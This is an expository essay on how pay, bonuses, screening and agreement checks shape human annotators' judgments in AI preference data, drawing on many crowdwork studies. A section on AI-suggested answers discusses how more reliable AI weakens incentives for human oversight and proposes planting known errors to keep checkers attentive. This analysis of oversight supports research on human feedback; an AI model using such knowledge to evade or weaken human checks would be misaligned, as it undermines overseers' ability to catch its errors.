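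Dutz and colleagues found something similar in Norway when they weighted the high-incentive sample by age, gender, immigration status and schooling. The sample overstated the share of people who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points before weighting and by 4.6 afterwards. The people attracted by the higher incentive had very different earnings from the others but did not differ detectably on those four traits. Other adjustment methods, including machine learning, also left substantial bias.

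How well weighting works for moral judgments depends on how closely people's values follow their demographics. Hsieh and Kocielnik found no consistent demographic differences between the people attracted by different rewards, even where their values differed. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed how 4,309 annotators with recorded moral values judged online comments. They split the annotators into random halves and looked for traits that predicted ratings in both. Concern for protecting people from harm was the only trait that did so by itself. Age and gender did not, though women may judge some gendered slurs more harshly.

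*That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) found no significant link between annotators' moral profiles and their age or gender, but with only 57 annotators it could easily have missed a moderate one. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found that men and more educated people gave lower harm ratings, so weighting by gender and education could still remove some bias.

A developer could weight by values instead. The European Social Survey measures Schwartz's values, so population figures exist for the countries it covers, and a vendor could ask everyone who signs up the same questions. This would help with the values on the questionnaire, but people who answer it identically can still disagree about a particular reply. In the PluriHarms data, demographic and psychological traits together explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed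 the traits to interact. Those figures are low partly because the prompts varied so much in harmfulness. Even so, if a developer weighted on every trait in that study, pay could still skew the sample considerably by attracting people whose views differ for reasons nobody measured.

### Paying for people from particular groups

A developer can pay for more annotators from underrepresented groups instead of heavily weighting the few answers it has from them. This gives people outside those groups a reason to claim that they belong to them.

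Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, measured how often people misrepresent themselves to get into paid studies. They asked 1,108 American workers on Mechanical Turk about themselves in surveys where no answer paid better than another. Later they offered the same workers paid studies that were open only to certain people, and counted workers as impostors if they changed their earlier answer to get in. In four cases they also repeated the question when nothing depended on the answer.

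| Requirement | Share of the panel who met it | Impostors among paid respondents | Changed answers when nothing depended on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a cat or a dog | 70% | 24% | not measured |
| Is female | 49% | 25% | 0% |
| Was raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Has a cat and a dog | 19% | 71% | not measured |
| Is 50 or older | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |

The last column rules out forgetfulness as the main explanation. Small groups tend to fare worst because outsiders far outnumber members. Suppose one outsider in five is willing to lie, and these people are as likely to take part as real members. Impostors then make up 17% of a group's recorded members if the group is half the pool, and 79% if it is 5% of the pool. If a project pays extra for members of a small religious minority, its data could therefore consist mostly of outsiders' guesses about that minority.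 Weighting would make this worse, since small groups often get the largest weights.

Impostors distorted the results in different ways. Men posing as women said they liked pink phone cases more than the women did, presumably because they answered as they imagined women would. In the Catholic study, respondents rated their agreement with a statement by Pope Francis that a person who thinks only of building walls is not Christian. People raised Catholic averaged 3.93 out of 5 and the impostors 3.38, possibly because the impostors gave their own opinion. Combined in that study's proportions, the two groups would average 3.72. A developer cannot apply a standard correction because it does not know whether its impostors are exaggerating a stereotype or reporting their own views.

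Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend asking people about themselves before they have anything to gain by lying, and later showing the paid study only to those who qualify. They tested workers on a single website in the 2010s, but warn that other platforms may have the same problem. Their remedy is harder to use with experts. On a platform known to pay lawyers and doctors far more than other annotators, people know which answer pays before they sign up, so the vendor has to ask for proof. One of the three researchers asked for proof in a study for people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 workers began it, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot, although some may have been genuine reviewers who didn't think it was worth the trouble.

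## Does more pay, or a bonus for quality, make people judge more carefully?

Once people have agreed to take part, how they are paid still affects how much thought they give each answer. Suppose a platform pays 50 cents for each comparison like the one about the Christmas request. An annotator who takes four minutes to read both replies and think them over finishes 15 comparisons an hour and earns $7.50, while someone who skims them in one minute earns $30.

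Now suppose the employer checks one item in ten, and that skimmers fail half of these checks while careful annotators pass them all. A skimmer goes through six checks an hour and fails three, so each failure has to cost $7.50 before careful work pays as well. That is a full hour of careful earnings. In general, the break-even penalty is

$$F = \frac{w\,(1 - t_s/t_c)}{k f},$$

where $w$ is the pay per item, $t_s$ and $t_c$ are the minutes that skimming and careful work take, $k$ is the share of items checked, and $f$ is the share of checks that a skimmer fails.

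Raising the piece rate doesn't solve the problem, because it raises the reward for skimming in the same proportion. If the rate doubles from 50 cents to $1 an item, the penalty needed to deter skimming also doubles, from $7.50 to $15. Higher pay can help if the penalty is the loss of the work itself. Suppose a careful annotator earns $7.50 an hour at 50 cents an item and could earn $7 an hour elsewhere. Each hour of suspension costs this person only 50 cents, so a failed check would have to lead to 15 hours of suspension, on average, to deter skimming. At $1 an item, the annotator earns $15 an hour and loses $8 for each hour suspended, so just under two hours is enough. Economists call this the efficiency-wage argument, in which people work more carefully to keep a job that pays more than they could earn elsewhere.

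All this assumes that careful people pass the checks. If a moral comparison splits people 70 to 30 and the reviewer sides with the majority, a sincere annotator fails 30% of the time on average, and someone clicking at random fails 50% of the time. The break-even penalty then rises to $8.82, and sincere annotators lose $3.97 of their $7.50 hourly pay to it. On a 55 to 45 split, they keep only 97 cents an hour. Such a penalty deters skimming, but it also leaves sincere annotators little reason to do the work.

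### Higher pay with no conditions attached

In the best-known early experiments, in 2009, Mason and Watts varied the fixed payment for each task on Mechanical Turk. The tasks, ordering images and solving word puzzles, had correct answers. Workers completed more tasks when the payment was higher, but quality did not improve, according to Mao, Kamar and colleagues in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013). Mason and Watts thought that higher payments led workers to see the task as worth more, so those workers did not feel better paid. The structure of the payment mattered more than the amount. Workers put in more effort when they had to finish a whole bundle of tasks to be paid than when they were paid for each one.

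Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay improved quality. They offered 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. After accepting, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar however well they did. Others learned that they would get the dollar only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and a third group heard nothing about a bonus. The researchers also promised some randomly chosen workers in each group the basic 50 cents if they found at least one mistake.

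A one-dollar bonus led workers to find 1.3 more mistakes on average, whether or not it was conditional. The conditional bonus cost less, with total pay of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50, because not everyone earned it. Among workers with no bonus, those promised basic pay found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who were not.

Ho and colleagues explain both results by what workers believe about rejection. On Mechanical Turk an employer can refuse to pay for work it dislikes, and a refusal also hurts the worker's approval rating, which many employers use to decide whom to admit. In their model, a worker chooses the quality $q$ that maximises

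$$U(q) = w\,P_{\text{base}}(q) + b\,P_{\text{bonus}}(q) - c(q).$$

Here $w$ is the basic pay, $b$ is the bonus, and $c(q)$ is the worker's cost of producing work of quality $q$. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about the chance of getting each payment. If workers think better work is more likely to pass, a higher $w$ gives them a reason to take more care, even if the employer never mentions quality. Guaranteeing the basic pay removes that reason, because $P_{\text{base}}$ is then the same whatever the worker does. Extra pay may have had no effect in the earlier experiments because the tasks were easy or the instructions had already told workers what was good enough.

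A further experiment by Ho and colleagues makes it less likely that gratitude explains the effect of the extra dollar. Gratitude was another possible explanation because the workers heard about the dollar only after accepting the job. In the further experiment, the researchers invited 800 people to say whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. People who knew from the start that they would earn $1.50 did about as well as people who expected 50 cents and then got a surprise dollar, and both groups did better than people who earned only 50 cents.

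People who are unsure of being paid seem to work harder, but when they compare moral views, some of that effort may go into guessing what the reviewer wants. Guaranteed payment removes the reason to guess, but it may also make people less careful, if the results on typos carry over to value judgments.

### Which tasks respond to a bonus

Ho and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus in the typo task and the threshold for earning it. A bonus of five cents on top of the base pay of 50 cents had little or no effect. Each additional dollar went with 1.4 more mistakes found, though the gains shrank as the bonus grew. The threshold mattered less than the size. People did about equally well when they had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes others found, but requiring 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

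A vague standard can produce more effort than a clear one. Workers who had to find "25% of the typos found by others" found 1.9 more mistakes than workers who had to find five. The article contained 20 mistakes, so the percentage target could never require more than five. But workers with that target didn't know how many mistakes there were, and probably aimed higher to be safe.

Ho and colleagues then tried a $1 bonus on two more tasks. They suspected that a bonus works only where extra effort improves results, and used time spent as a rough measure of effort.

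| Task | Did more time go with better work? | Effect of a quality bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | Yes, 0.42 more found per minute | 1.3 more found |
| Comparing images | Yes, 0.17 more correct per minute | Better than any other payment tried |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | No | No clear effect |

Workers already got 95% of the handwritten words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. They had more room with the speech recordings, where they got 75% right, but a dollar bonus apparently didn't help people who couldn't make out an accent. The time measurements are only correlations, and four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern agrees with Camerer and Hogarth's older review of 74 papers, which found that payment for performance helped on tasks where trying harder improves the result.

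The size of a bonus may matter less than whether it has just changed. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that larger bonuses alone changed neither quality nor effort. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, changing the bonus between them affected both quality and effort. Mao and colleagues add that quality rose when the bonus was raised and fell when it was cut. Ho and colleagues point out that the smallest bonus in the study was already four times the basic pay of one cent, and that there was no group without a bonus, so the study may have compared large bonuses with larger ones. Mercor's workers described to Dzieza annotation projects in which pay fell as the work went on. Annotators on such projects may become less careful after a cut, even if the new rate would have satisfied someone who had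 never seen the earlier one.

Ho and colleagues advise employers to run a small pilot at a fixed rate, plot quality against time spent, and offer a bonus only if the two rise together. They could measure quality because all four of their tasks had correct answers. Moral comparisons offer no such measure. Agreement with the majority can't serve as one, because a person who thinks for ten minutes and ends up in the minority has not done worse work.

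But part of a moral comparison does have correct answers. Before choosing between the replies to the Christmas request, an annotator has to notice that reply A offers an honest message to send instead, and that reply B invents details the mother might ask about. A question about what each reply contains can test whether the annotator noticed, without testing their morals. More time would plausibly produce better answers to such questions, so a bonus for them might work as it did with typos. It is much less clear that more time improves the verdict, since someone may answer quickly because they have held a view for decades, or slowly because they are trying to remember the guidelines.

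### Paying by the item, the minute or the mark

Mao and colleagues compared three ways of paying people regardless of the quality of their work. They borrowed the task from Planet Hunters, a project where volunteers look for planets around distant stars. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star looks slightly dimmer, so volunteers search graphs of its brightness for small dips. Some dips are obvious, but others disappear in the ordinary variation. The Planet Hunters team had added simulated dips to some of the graphs, so the researchers knew where those dips were.

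In the main experiment, 356 workers on Mechanical Turk examined more than 17,000 graphs. The researchers randomly assigned them to earn 3.31 cents per graph, 8 cents per minute or 1.97 cents for each dip they marked. They had used a pilot to choose rates that would give similar hourly earnings. Workers paid by the graph earned $5.58 an hour, and the others earned $4.80. To prevent the crudest abuses, the software required at least five seconds per graph, allowed at most eight marks, and ended the session after three minutes without activity.

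In the table, precision is the share of workers' marks that fell on a simulated dip, and recall is the share of simulated dips that workers marked.

| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66% | 45% |
| Per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71% | 50% |
| Per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 64% | 49% |
| None (volunteers) | 50 | 1.25 | 66% | 52% |

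Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph than those paid by the graph, and did better on both measures. Their accuracy was about five percentage points higher, a smaller difference than the extra time might suggest. At 8 cents a minute, each graph cost about 4.6 cents, 40% more than under the piece rate, so an employer with a fixed budget has to choose between more graphs and better ones.

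Payment per mark biased workers toward marking too many dips. They marked about 40% more than the workers paid by the minute, and more of their marks were wrong. They weren't necessarily cheating. Mao and colleagues had suspected that people who earn money for each dip might come to see more of them when the graph is ambiguous. If they are right, adversarial testers who earn money only for harmful replies may come to see more harm without being dishonest. The researchers could count the false alarms in the planet task, but extra reports of harm would look like evidence that the model was worse than it is.

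The volunteers are harder to compare with the paid groups because they were not randomly assigned, many were keen amateur astronomers, and they used a different interface with additional questions, which may account for some of their 50 seconds. They were less precise than two of the paid groups on the easiest graphs. On the hardest ones, they were more precise than workers paid by the graph or the mark, and found more of the dips than workers paid by the graph. Interest in the subject may keep people looking when a piece rate would encourage them to move on. That would be a reason to use volunteers for difficult moral judgments, but the research on survey participation suggests that volunteers also differ from everyone else in their values.

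When Mao and colleagues asked workers why they had stopped, many said they were worried about the quality of their work. Some feared a rejection that would damage their approval rating, and others seemed to want to do a good job. If we assume that workers paid by the piece think only about the next payment, we will therefore overestimate how many will skim, at least when they do not know how strict the employer is.

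Mao and colleagues let people spend as long as they liked on each graph, within a one-hour limit for the whole session. A cap on the paid time per item, like the one the Telus worker described, would probably remove much of the benefit of an hourly wage.

### Careless answers and borrowed ones

Care can vary widely among paid panels when employers have little control over it. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research*, tested the attention, comprehension, honesty and reliability of about 4,000 people from Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch, Prolific and two commercial survey panels. When they let anyone take part, only Prolific did well on all four measures. When they admitted only people with good approval ratings, CloudResearch did well too, but quality on Mechanical Turk remained very low. Three of the five researchers worked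 for Prolific, so the ranking calls for some caution. The five sources also recruit different people, so the comparison cannot show how any particular rate of pay would affect quality.

Approval ratings did not predict who gave good data, so the threat of a lower rating looks like a weak safeguard in surveys. Employers can rarely tell a careless opinion from a careful one, so they have little basis for rejecting careless work. The worst data came from people on Mechanical Turk who called the site their main source of income but spent few hours a week on it. This is surprising, since one would expect people who depend on the work to protect it. But that combination of answers is odd, and some of these respondents may have answered the questions about their income as carelessly as the rest.

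People can now use chatbots to produce answers that look carefully considered without thinking about the question. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that between 33% and 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported that 34% of their participants on Prolific said they had used one to answer open-ended survey questions. The first figure is inferred from text and keystrokes in a small group, and the second depends on participants being honest about their use. Both figures predate the current models and concern writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort.

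Annotators who only have to click on the better of two replies have less to gain from asking a chatbot, but they also leave no text to examine afterwards. Unlike random clicks, a chatbot's answers would skew the data in one direction, because a thousand annotators who consult the same chatbot would all report its preference. The developer would then be paying human rates for AI feedback and recording it as human judgment.

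### Paying for care that nobody can see

Economists study this kind of problem with principal–agent models, in which a principal wants an agent to do something but cannot see how hard the agent is trying. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), written by overlapping teams, apply such a model to preference data.

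In the simplest version, an annotator treats each comparison carefully with probability $\theta$ and otherwise flips a coin. If a share $p$ of the population prefers reply A, a careful annotator chooses A with probability $p$, as though drawn at random from that population. The recorded probability is then

$$P(\text{A}) = \theta p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta).$$

This is the same as the random clicking in the earlier example, except that annotators now decide how often to do it. They choose $\theta$ to make

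$$U = G(\text{pay}) - E(\theta)$$

as large as possible on average. $G$ is the value of the money to the annotator, and $E$ is the effort. Each further step towards perfect care costs more effort than the last. The model also assumes that annotators dislike risk, so a certain $10 is worth more to them than an even chance of $20.

The company wants good data at low cost but sees only the results of $n$ checked items. Under a pass-or-fail contract, the annotator gets a bonus if an estimate of $\theta$ from those items is high enough. Under a linear contract, pay rises in proportion to the average score. The company always does somewhat worse than if it could observe effort directly. Liu and colleagues prove that this shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under the best linear contract, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the best pass-or-fail one. No other type of contract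 improves on the linear rate. Going from 100 checked items to 10,000 cuts the shortfall a hundredfold under the linear contract and about fourteenfold under the pass-or-fail one.

A rough argument explains the two rates. Under linear pay, the company chooses how much to pay for each extra point of measured quality, and the amount that makes care worthwhile doesn't depend on $n$. An honest annotator's average score still depends partly on luck, and the variance due to luck falls like $1/n$. The extra pay a cautious person needs to accept this risk is roughly proportional to that variance, so the loss also falls like $1/n$.

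A pass-or-fail bonus has to be large enough to outweigh all the effort an annotator would save by not trying at all. With a large bonus and many checked items, a little more effort near the pass mark greatly improves the chance of passing, so annotators work until they are safely above the mark and more safety isn't worth the effort. If $n$ is the number of checked items, $z$ is the margin of safety in standard errors of the score, and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the benefit of a little more effort is proportional to $\sqrt{n}\,\varphi(z)$. Annotators stop when this benefit equals the burden of the extra effort. If that burden stays fixed as $n$ grows, the margin is about $\sqrt{\log n}$ and the chance of failure is about $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. A few people who did the work therefore still lose the entire bonus, and the company has to pay everyone for that risk.

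This result depends on letting annotators choose any level of effort. If they could only be careful or careless, the company could set the pass mark between the two, and mistakes would become exponentially rare as $n$ grew. An earlier paper by Frick and colleagues showed this and found that pass-or-fail contracts were best in that setting. Real annotators can read one reply closely and skim the other, so it seems more realistic to let effort vary continuously.

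The number of checked items is not the whole story, because some items reveal much more about effort than others. Liu and colleagues measure this with Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation tells a statistician about an unknown quantity. Under the linear contract, the loss is proportional to $1/(\mathcal{I}n)$, where $\mathcal{I}$ is the information in a single check. Suppose the company knows how the population divides and compares each answer with that. For an annotator who is almost always careful, the coin-flip model gives

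$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

This value is 1.78 when people split 90 to 10, 0.19 when they split 70 to 30, and 0.01 when they split 55 to 45. One comparison with a 90 to 10 split therefore gives as much information about an annotator's care as nine with a 70 to 30 split or 176 with a 55 to 45 split. Answers to a closely contested moral question give almost no evidence of whether anyone read it, because coin flips would produce nearly the same split.

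The golden-questions paper concludes that a company should check annotators with items whose answers are nearly certain but which look like all the others. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to choose such items from existing preference data and tested them on Prolific. The items revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual survey check of telling people to select a particular option. For cases where even experts disagree, the companion paper proposes comparing an annotator's answers with one another instead of with an expert's.

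The easy questions do have to look like the rest, because an annotator who recognises them can answer them carefully and the others at random. Even if the easy questions are well disguised, annotators may read everything but think hard only about the questions that seem to have an answer. The model excludes this possibility by using a single $\theta$ for each annotator across all items.

The model also leaves out strategic responses, since its annotators either report a preference or flip a coin, and never report the answer the company seems to want. Someone who gave the company's apparent answer on every item would pass the golden questions and look careful, while biasing the contested comparisons toward the company's view. So even if these contracts work as intended and get annotators to put in more effort, they don't protect against the pressure to adopt an employer's opinions that comes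 from being checked against its answers.

### When an AI assistant is usually right

On many annotation platforms, an AI model now suggests an answer, and a person confirms or corrects it. This should save time, but it weakens the person's incentive to check. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises their work: more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate the people who oversee it.

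Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. Suppose the assistant is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and an annotator who puts in effort $e$ notices an error with probability $q(e)$. The submitted answer is then correct with probability

$$1 - \epsilon\,\big(1 - q(e)\big).$$

If an assistant's suggestions are wrong a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, someone who accepts them all without checking is right $1-\epsilon$ of the time. Careful checking can add at most $\epsilon$ to that, so a payment for correct answers rewards checking less as the assistant improves.

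Suppose a proper check takes three minutes, the annotator values that time at 50 cents, and the check always catches any error. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, a bonus for correct answers has to be at least $5 per item to make checking worthwhile. The minimum rises to $50 at one error in a hundred and $500 at one in a thousand. The employer also has to pay that bonus on nearly every item, because nearly every answer is correct even without a check.

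More elaborate payment rules, such as a prize for a perfect record over many items, might be cheaper. But Yin and colleagues show that no payment based only on accuracy avoids the problem completely. This includes random spot checks, ordinary gold questions and payment for agreeing with other annotators. Still, the result is less dramatic for these rules than the word "collapse" suggests. For annotators who don't mind risk, the minimum payment in the general theorem grows with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, so it only triples when the error rate $\epsilon$ falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. The theorem gives only a lower limit, and the best real contract might cost a good deal more.

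Their remedy is to make the assistant wrong on purpose. On a small, randomly chosen share of items, $\rho$, the system shows a suggestion that the employer knows to be false, and the annotator earns a bonus $b$ for correcting it. Since nobody can pick out these items without doing the check, it pays to check everything. The best level of effort for the annotator satisfies

$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e),$$

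where $\mu(b)$ is the value of the bonus to the annotator, $q'(e)$ is how much a little more effort improves the chance of noticing an error, and $c'(e)$ is what that effort costs. The assistant's real error rate does not appear. In the example, planting errors in 5% of items with a $10 bonus for each correction is enough to pay for a three-minute check, at an average cost of 50 cents an item. It makes no difference whether the assistant is otherwise wrong one time in ten or one in a million.

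Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on an election survey and a protein dataset, and found that it reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70% to 80% less money. The annotators were simulated and put in exactly the effort the theory predicts, so these tests don't show whether paid people would respond the same way or fail to spot the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest planting real mistakes that the assistant made in the past, which would be harder to recognise.

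The scheme works only with answers that are known to be false. If an assistant falsely says that reply A tells the user to lie, an annotator who has read reply A can correct it, so planting such errors would reward careful reading. Planting a verdict that reply B is better would test agreement with the employer, as a gold question on that point would.

Annotators can also consult their own chatbots, whose suggestions the employer doesn't control. The employer would then have to look for items that chatbots get wrong. Such items become scarcer every year in factual work as models improve, and for value judgments the employer would first have to define what counts as wrong.

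## What do people report when they are paid to agree?

Employers who cannot check an annotator's judgment against the truth can still compare it with their own judgment, or with that of other annotators or the researchers who will use the data. Annotators who agree can earn a bonus, approval of their work, or the job itself.

Gold questions are the most familiar check of this kind. According to Masakhane's *annotation quality control*, an employer may remove annotators who repeatedly fail them and exclude their earlier work. When the question is a value judgment, that threat gives annotators a reason to choose the reply they think the employer would accept instead of the one they think is better.

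Under output agreement, an annotator earns money for giving the same answer as another annotator, so the rule needs no answer key. It works well when most careful people arrive at the right answer, because looking for that answer is then the best way to match, but it causes problems when careful people disagree.

### A dollar for matching

Suppose that this time 70% of annotators prefer reply B, the cover story for the man avoiding his mother, and 30% prefer A, the honest message. Each annotator earns $1 for matching another annotator picked at random. Someone who prefers A but thinks 70% of the others will pick B can expect to earn 30 cents by reporting A and 70 cents by reporting B. People who prefer B face no conflict, because they can expect to earn more by reporting their own view.

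If every supporter of A reasons this way, the 70–30 split enters the data as a unanimous vote for B. Sincere answers would have moved A's score minus B's towards $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$, but unanimous answers move it towards $\ln(0/1)$, which has no finite value. The training penalty keeps shrinking as B's lead grows and never reaches zero, so these records set no limit on the lead. In practice the lead stops growing because training ends or because other, similar records limit it. The strength of the learned preference then has little to do with how many people share it.

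More generally, if the bonus is $b$ and an annotator expects a share $m$ of the others to report A, switching from A to B gains

$$b\,(1 - 2m).$$

This calculation uses only the expected share, not the true one. Even if 70% of annotators privately preferred A, they would all do better by reporting B if each expected most others to report B. Nobody would discover the mistake, because everyone would keep matching and earning the dollar.

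Some people will give up money to avoid reporting a view they don't hold. Suppose the amount is spread evenly among A's supporters, from nothing to $2 an item. At first, a fifth of them switch for the extra 40 cents. That cuts A's recorded share from 30% to 24%, which raises the gain from switching to 52 cents, so a few more switch. If annotators keep responding to these changes, A's share settles at 21%. If the amounts range only from nothing to $1, the switching continues until nobody reports A.

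Annotators with a minority view earn less for answering sincerely when the bonus depends on matching the majority of a panel than when it depends on matching one person. If nine other annotators each have a 70% chance of picking B, the majority picks B about 90% of the time, so someone who prefers A and says so can expect only about 10 cents from a $1 bonus.

Once everyone reports B, a lone dissenter loses the whole dollar. The same would be true if everyone clicked the left-hand reply without reading it. That is an uninformative equilibrium, in which answers are unrelated to people's views and nobody gains by changing alone. More elaborate payment rules are designed to correct this, for instance by paying less for matching on a common answer.

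### Hiring people who agree

Employers can also reward agreement with access to work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early RLHF project in which OpenAI gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 of its own example comparisons. Most of the real comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, and low agreement complicated Scale's quality control. The paper also warns against using the same pool of people to train and evaluate a model. A good result would show that the model had learned to satisfy those people, but not that their judgments captured what mattered.

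By 2022 OpenAI was choosing annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the selection process for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers flagged sensitive content in a set of texts and ranked several replies to the same prompts, then had candidates do both tasks, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each. They also rated the candidates' written replies to delicate prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. The flagging task was meant to find people who were good at noticing sensitive content, which is a real skill. But ranking replies is partly a matter of taste, so that task favoured candidates who shared the researchers' taste.

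Meta required more agreement for Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) describes one test in which candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. To pass another test, which included questions on sensitive topics, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers.

A test like the first one can change the data even if everyone answers sincerely. Suppose every careful candidate agrees with the team on 21 of the 31 questions, and the other ten are contested. Half the candidates have an 80% chance of agreeing with the team on each contested question, and the other half have a 50% chance. If passing requires matching the team on at least six of the ten, about 97% of the first group pass, but only 38% of the second. On similar questions later, the full pool of candidates would have chosen the team's view 65% of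 the time, while those who passed choose it 72% of the time. Candidates who guess what the test measures can also improve their chances by answering as they think Meta would, and may keep doing so once hired.

These methods were common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes agreement with other annotators and with experts as the two standard screening criteria. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects in which the annotators with the highest agreement become "super raters".

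### Discarding the answers that don't fit

Recent evidence comes mainly from teams that release their datasets, and several of them remove disagreement after the annotators have finished. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons with over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people rated each pair of replies on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most. If those three differed by more than two points, it dropped the item because it judged that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. Otherwise it averaged the three and rounded to a whole number.

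The table applies these rules to some invented ratings.

| Ratings | Ratings kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2, 2, 2 | −2, −2, −2 | Clear preference for the first reply, no sign of dissent |
| −2, −2, 2 | None | Item dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Rounds to a tie, which the reward model does not train on |

In the first row, a three-to-two split becomes unanimous without anyone changing their answer. In the other two, the reward model is never trained on the item. These rules remove some mistaken ratings, which helps, especially in the parts of the dataset about code and science, but they also remove sincere minority views. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect, and acknowledge that it is so high partly because they filtered out disagreement.

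*Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several kinds of media, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on which output was better. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected judgments about whether an AI agent had shared too much personal information, took a gentler approach. When there was no clear majority, the team collected more judgments instead of dropping the item. It also reviewed suspicious annotators by hand before removing them, but then removed all their work.

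Software could also remove dissent before anyone expresses it. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) propose predicting which annotators will disagree with the majority and not giving them the task, to save money. They developed this method for labelling images and define a "minority report" as an incorrect response. That assumption is fair for most pictures of traffic, but on the Christmas request the method would exclude the people most likely to object to the majority's choice.

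Filtering gives annotators no reason to conform if they have already been paid and never hear about it, but it does if the vendor counts the discarded answers against them. The US annotators who described unexplained rejections and accuracy targets had good reason to suspect that their vendors did this.

### Better answers to factual questions

Paying people to agree has some experimental support. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared social and financial incentives for Mechanical Turk workers who answered questions about what a website contained. Some schemes appealed to duty or solidarity, while others tied pay to accuracy or to agreement with other workers. Most had weak effects. Workers gave more accurate answers when a scheme involved money and made them think about how others would respond. The two most effective schemes were a penalty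 for disagreeing with other workers and the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted.

This works for content analysis because everyone is looking at the same website. If a page has a search box, most people who look for it will find it, so a worker can best predict their answers by looking carefully too. On the Christmas request, predicting other people's answers leads A's supporters away from their own view and towards the majority's.

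Because Shaw and colleagues knew the right answers, they could also tell improvement from conformity. An employer who scored moral judgments by agreement with the majority would have no such check. In the 70–30 example, that score would rise from 70% to 100%, and the bonus would appear to have worked very well.

### Paying people to report a norm

Economists deliberately pay people to agree to learn what a group considers acceptable. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published the most popular method in 2013. Görges and Nosenzo illustrate it in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics* (2020) with someone who boards a bus without a mask. Participants rate how socially appropriate this is, usually on a four-point scale, and earn money only if they choose the same rating as most other participants. To earn it, they have to guess what the others will choose, and a shared norm is the obvious basis for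 a guess.

The method therefore measures people's beliefs about other people, which may be wrong. Görges and Nosenzo cite research from Britain in 2020, which found that before the lockdown most people approved of social distancing but thought that most others did not. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A survey that paid people to match one another's answers at that time could have found a norm against distancing even though most people favoured it. The mistaken belief is useful to researchers studying norms, because it affects how people behave, but in preference data it would be an error that nobody could detect from the chosen and rejected replies.

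Participants can also coordinate on something unrelated to norms. Fallucchi and Nosenzo tested this by adding faces to the rating scale, with an oversized green smiley next to one answer. According to Görges and Nosenzo, the faces made little difference when people shared a clear norm. When they did not, more people chose the answer with the conspicuous label. The same could happen in annotation when a question has no settled answer. An annotator with no idea what others think of a white lie might pick the longer reply or the refusal because it seems the obvious one to match on.

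In most experiments, however, the money has had little effect. Veselý (2015), in *Elicitation of normative and fairness judgments*, found virtually the same ratings with and without it. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, had 1,228 people on Mechanical Turk rate ways of dividing $10 with a stranger. Some earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, while others gave their own opinion for a fixed fee. The average ratings were practically identical. König-Kersting points out that people's own views and the norm were well aligned on this question, so participants would have given much the same answer whichever they reported.

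Many participants also misunderstood the task, perhaps because the original instructions ask for people's own beliefs, but the pay depends on matching everyone else's. In König-Kersting's first experiment, only 44% could say afterwards what their pay had depended on. The calculation for the $1 bonus only holds if annotators understand the rule, and in a six-minute study many evidently don't. People who do the same job for months have more time to work out the rule.

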